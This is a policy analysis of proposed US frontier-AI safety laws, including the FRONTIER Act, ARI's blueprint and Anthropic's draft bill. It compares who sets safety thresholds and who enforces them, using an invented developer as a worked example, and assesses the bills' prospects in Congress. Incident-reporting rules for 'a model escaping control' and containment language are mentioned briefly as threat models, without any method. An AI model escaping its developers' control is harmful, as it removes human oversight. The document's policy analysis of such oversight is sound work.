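Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) says the bill would require covered developers to test their models, publish safety plans, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would review each developer regularly. They would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control.

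Only a federal judge could then halt the model, and only at the Commerce Department's request. The draft expressly bars every other agency from suspending a model, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this clause, because a government order had by then deprived it of its best models for nearly three weeks, but the clause would protect its rivals equally.

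Neither account of the draft mentions a government minimum for the safety plans. If the draft sets none, developers would still choose their own thresholds and the safeguards that apply when they are reached. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and proposed mandatory safety thresholds and risk assessments before companies train or internally deploy advanced models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). He also suggested a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could work on its successors. The thresholds would be a public floor if the government set them, but if each company set its own, the law would mainly add a delay.

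OpenAI's blueprint includes evaluations for severe risks, comparable transparency reports, third-party audits and a condition for government procurement. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that all of these depend on methods and documents that don't exist yet. Until common tests exist, developers would have to rely on their own. An auditor could confirm that OpenAI had run its tests, but would struggle to say whether the result was comparable with Google's. Google's proposal is less detailed and sets fewer explicit limits than Amodei's, in Common Dreams' judgement, and the same is true of OpenAI's.

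The main proposals compare as follows:

| Proposal | Who sets the threshold? | Who judges adequacy? | What does a crossing trigger? | What can the company change alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | The developer, subject to federal minimum rules | A licensed verifier that the developer chooses, for very large developers only | The company's own safeguards; a supplemental report if the verifier withdraws an earlier finding | Anything above the minimum, with a justification within 30 days |
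| ARI blueprint | The developer, subject to federal standards | The government | The company's own safeguards and notice to federal authorities | Anything above the current standard |
| Anthropic's draft bill | The developer | Registered evaluators review the company, with no known public standard | A report within 72 hours if an evaluator finds imminent risk | Apparently most of its safety plan |
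| Hazard levels | Federal agencies | Independent examiners | The safeguards that agencies assign to that level | Only measures beyond the required ones |
| Senate draft | Under negotiation | Under negotiation | Possibly a blocked release | Under negotiation |

### One company under two proposals

Sorrel is the invented developer whose newest model has doubled the pace of its research and whose 2,000 employees can copy that model's weights. In this example, Sorrel is very large by the FRONTIER Act's definition.

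Suppose first that Sorrel has an **adequate framework and ignores it**. Under the framework, only 50 people may copy the weights once research has doubled in speed. Sorrel confirms the doubling but leaves access open for 100 days.

Under the FRONTIER Act, Sorrel has broken its duty to follow its framework. The annual auditor or the verifier should find the violation, but the next report could be months away. The US Attorney General or a participating state's attorney general could then seek up to $100 million and a court order to cut access.

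The ARI blueprint would probably expose the problem sooner. If the doubling came with a material change in automation, Sorrel would have four business days to report the change and list the safeguards it had activated. It would have to leave the access limit off the list or falsely claim to have activated it, and a knowingly false filing carries a penalty. Examiners could compare the filing with Sorrel's access records.

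Suppose Sorrel has an **inadequate framework and follows it**. As before, its threshold is too high for the current model to reach, so all 2,000 people keep their access.

The FRONTIER Act's compliance auditor would find nothing wrong. The verifier should find a serious weakness and recommend the limit of 50:

- **Day 0:** the government and Sorrel receive the verifier's report.
- **Day 14:** Sorrel replies that it will "study access practices".
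- **Day 21:** the verifier says this isn't enough.
- **Day 30:** the government has that opinion, and Sorrel has published a redacted copy of the original report.

The next step depends on the Under Secretary's minimum rules. If they limit access to weights and bind developers as the sponsors intend, the Attorney General can go to court. If they don't, no official has a clear power to order the correction unless the danger is imminent. Sorrel must describe its plans on time, but the bill sets no penalty for a poor plan. Giving an official the power to order corrections based on a verifier's finding would close this gap.

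Under the ARI blueprint, the quarterly reports would show how much research AI was doing even though Sorrel had never crossed its own threshold. Government examiners would compare Sorrel's framework with the federal standard and could penalise the company for falling short. ARI adds that development or deployment should stop while a safeguard's adequacy is in dispute. That would give Sorrel a strong reason to settle quickly, but it would also let a mistaken examiner stop the company's work over an adequate safeguard. Sorrel would also pass if the first federal standard were as weak as its own framework.

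### Slow standards, weak agencies and large firms

Critics of any public floor can point out that models change faster than rules. The FRONTIER Act gives the Under Secretary 180 days to write the minimum requirements, and checking adequacy would take longer. Licensing rules are also allowed 180 days. Once the first suitable verifier is licensed, very large developers would have a year to hire one, and the verifier could then take up to six months between reports. The first verdict on adequacy might come two years after enactment.

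Supporters can reply that a floor doesn't have to name particular tests. A rule that a threshold may not be set above a doubling of research speed, or that a company must stop when it can't tell whether it has crossed a threshold, could remain workable through several generations of models. Duties with short deadlines, such as ARI's four-day filings, also don't depend on the next round of standards. The two-year wait for verifiers is harder to defend, and Congress could shorten it by letting government examiners make the first assessments.

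The FRONTIER Act may also leave its new office too weak to do its job. The LessWrong essay *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that a June draft authorised $100 million a year for three years and special pay for technical experts, while the July bill mentions the office mainly in its definitions. The bill lets the office charge fees, but only to cover the cost of registering developers. Another LessWrong essay, *Congress moves at tech pace*, points out that the bill also lacks the June draft's whistleblower protections. An employee could report a danger confidentially to the government but would have no new protection against being fired for it.

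Private verifiers, paid by the developers, would take some work off the office, but it would still have to decide whether each verifier's methods were good enough. That takes much the same expertise as judging the developers. ARI's answer is to fund permanent government teams, perhaps with the hiring rules of a national laboratory. This costs more at the start and works only if Congress funds it.

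Rules like these can favour large firms, because an audit takes up a larger share of a small company's budget. If a compliance audit cost $5 million a year, a developer that only just counted as large would pay $15 million over three years. That would equal 30% of its revenue in that period but 1.5% of its AI spending. For a company at the very large threshold, the same audits would cost 0.3% of revenue. Every company in the large tier has spent at least $1 billion on AI, so the audit alone is unlikely to keep many of them out of the market.

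Large firms could gain more by persuading the regulator to require safeguards they already have. ARI would reduce this danger by leaving the final decision to the regulator and letting it consider independent research, but this depends on the regulator having experts who can disagree with the companies.

A floor based on company size can also miss a small developer that builds a dangerous model. The FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary raise its computing, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them, so only Congress could extend the Act to a company that built a dangerous model with less computation. ARI's proposal would have the regulator raise or lower the computing threshold as needed and eventually replace it with a measure of capability.

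### Congress in December 2026

The FRONTIER Act was referred to two House committees the day it was introduced. Kelley (2026) reports in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's Democratic sponsors, pushed in August for a September committee vote and for new language on containing models after the Hugging Face break-in. The current Congress ends in early January, and any bill it hasn't passed by then will have to be reintroduced.

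Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will control both chambers in the new Congress, with at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats. They will need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI bill could probably get 60 votes. Overriding a presidential veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, so Democrats would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House.

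President Trump opposes binding AI rules, so a strong floor would probably need either enough Republican votes to override a veto or a change in the White House's position. Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms* (2026) predicts that investigations and fights over agency budgets will produce more results than new statutes will in the next two years. Wiblin suggests attaching AI provisions to bills that Congress has to pass anyway, and thinks whistleblower protection and mandatory incident reporting could win two-thirds support. Those two measures would help officials learn what developers are doing, but wouldn't set a minimum for developers' thresholds.

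Preserving stricter state laws, as Trahan's rewrite does, may win Democratic votes, but it would give up the uniform national rule that the July bill offered Republicans and the industry. If Obernolte and his Republican co-sponsors withdraw their support, the stronger version could pass the House and still fall short in the Senate.
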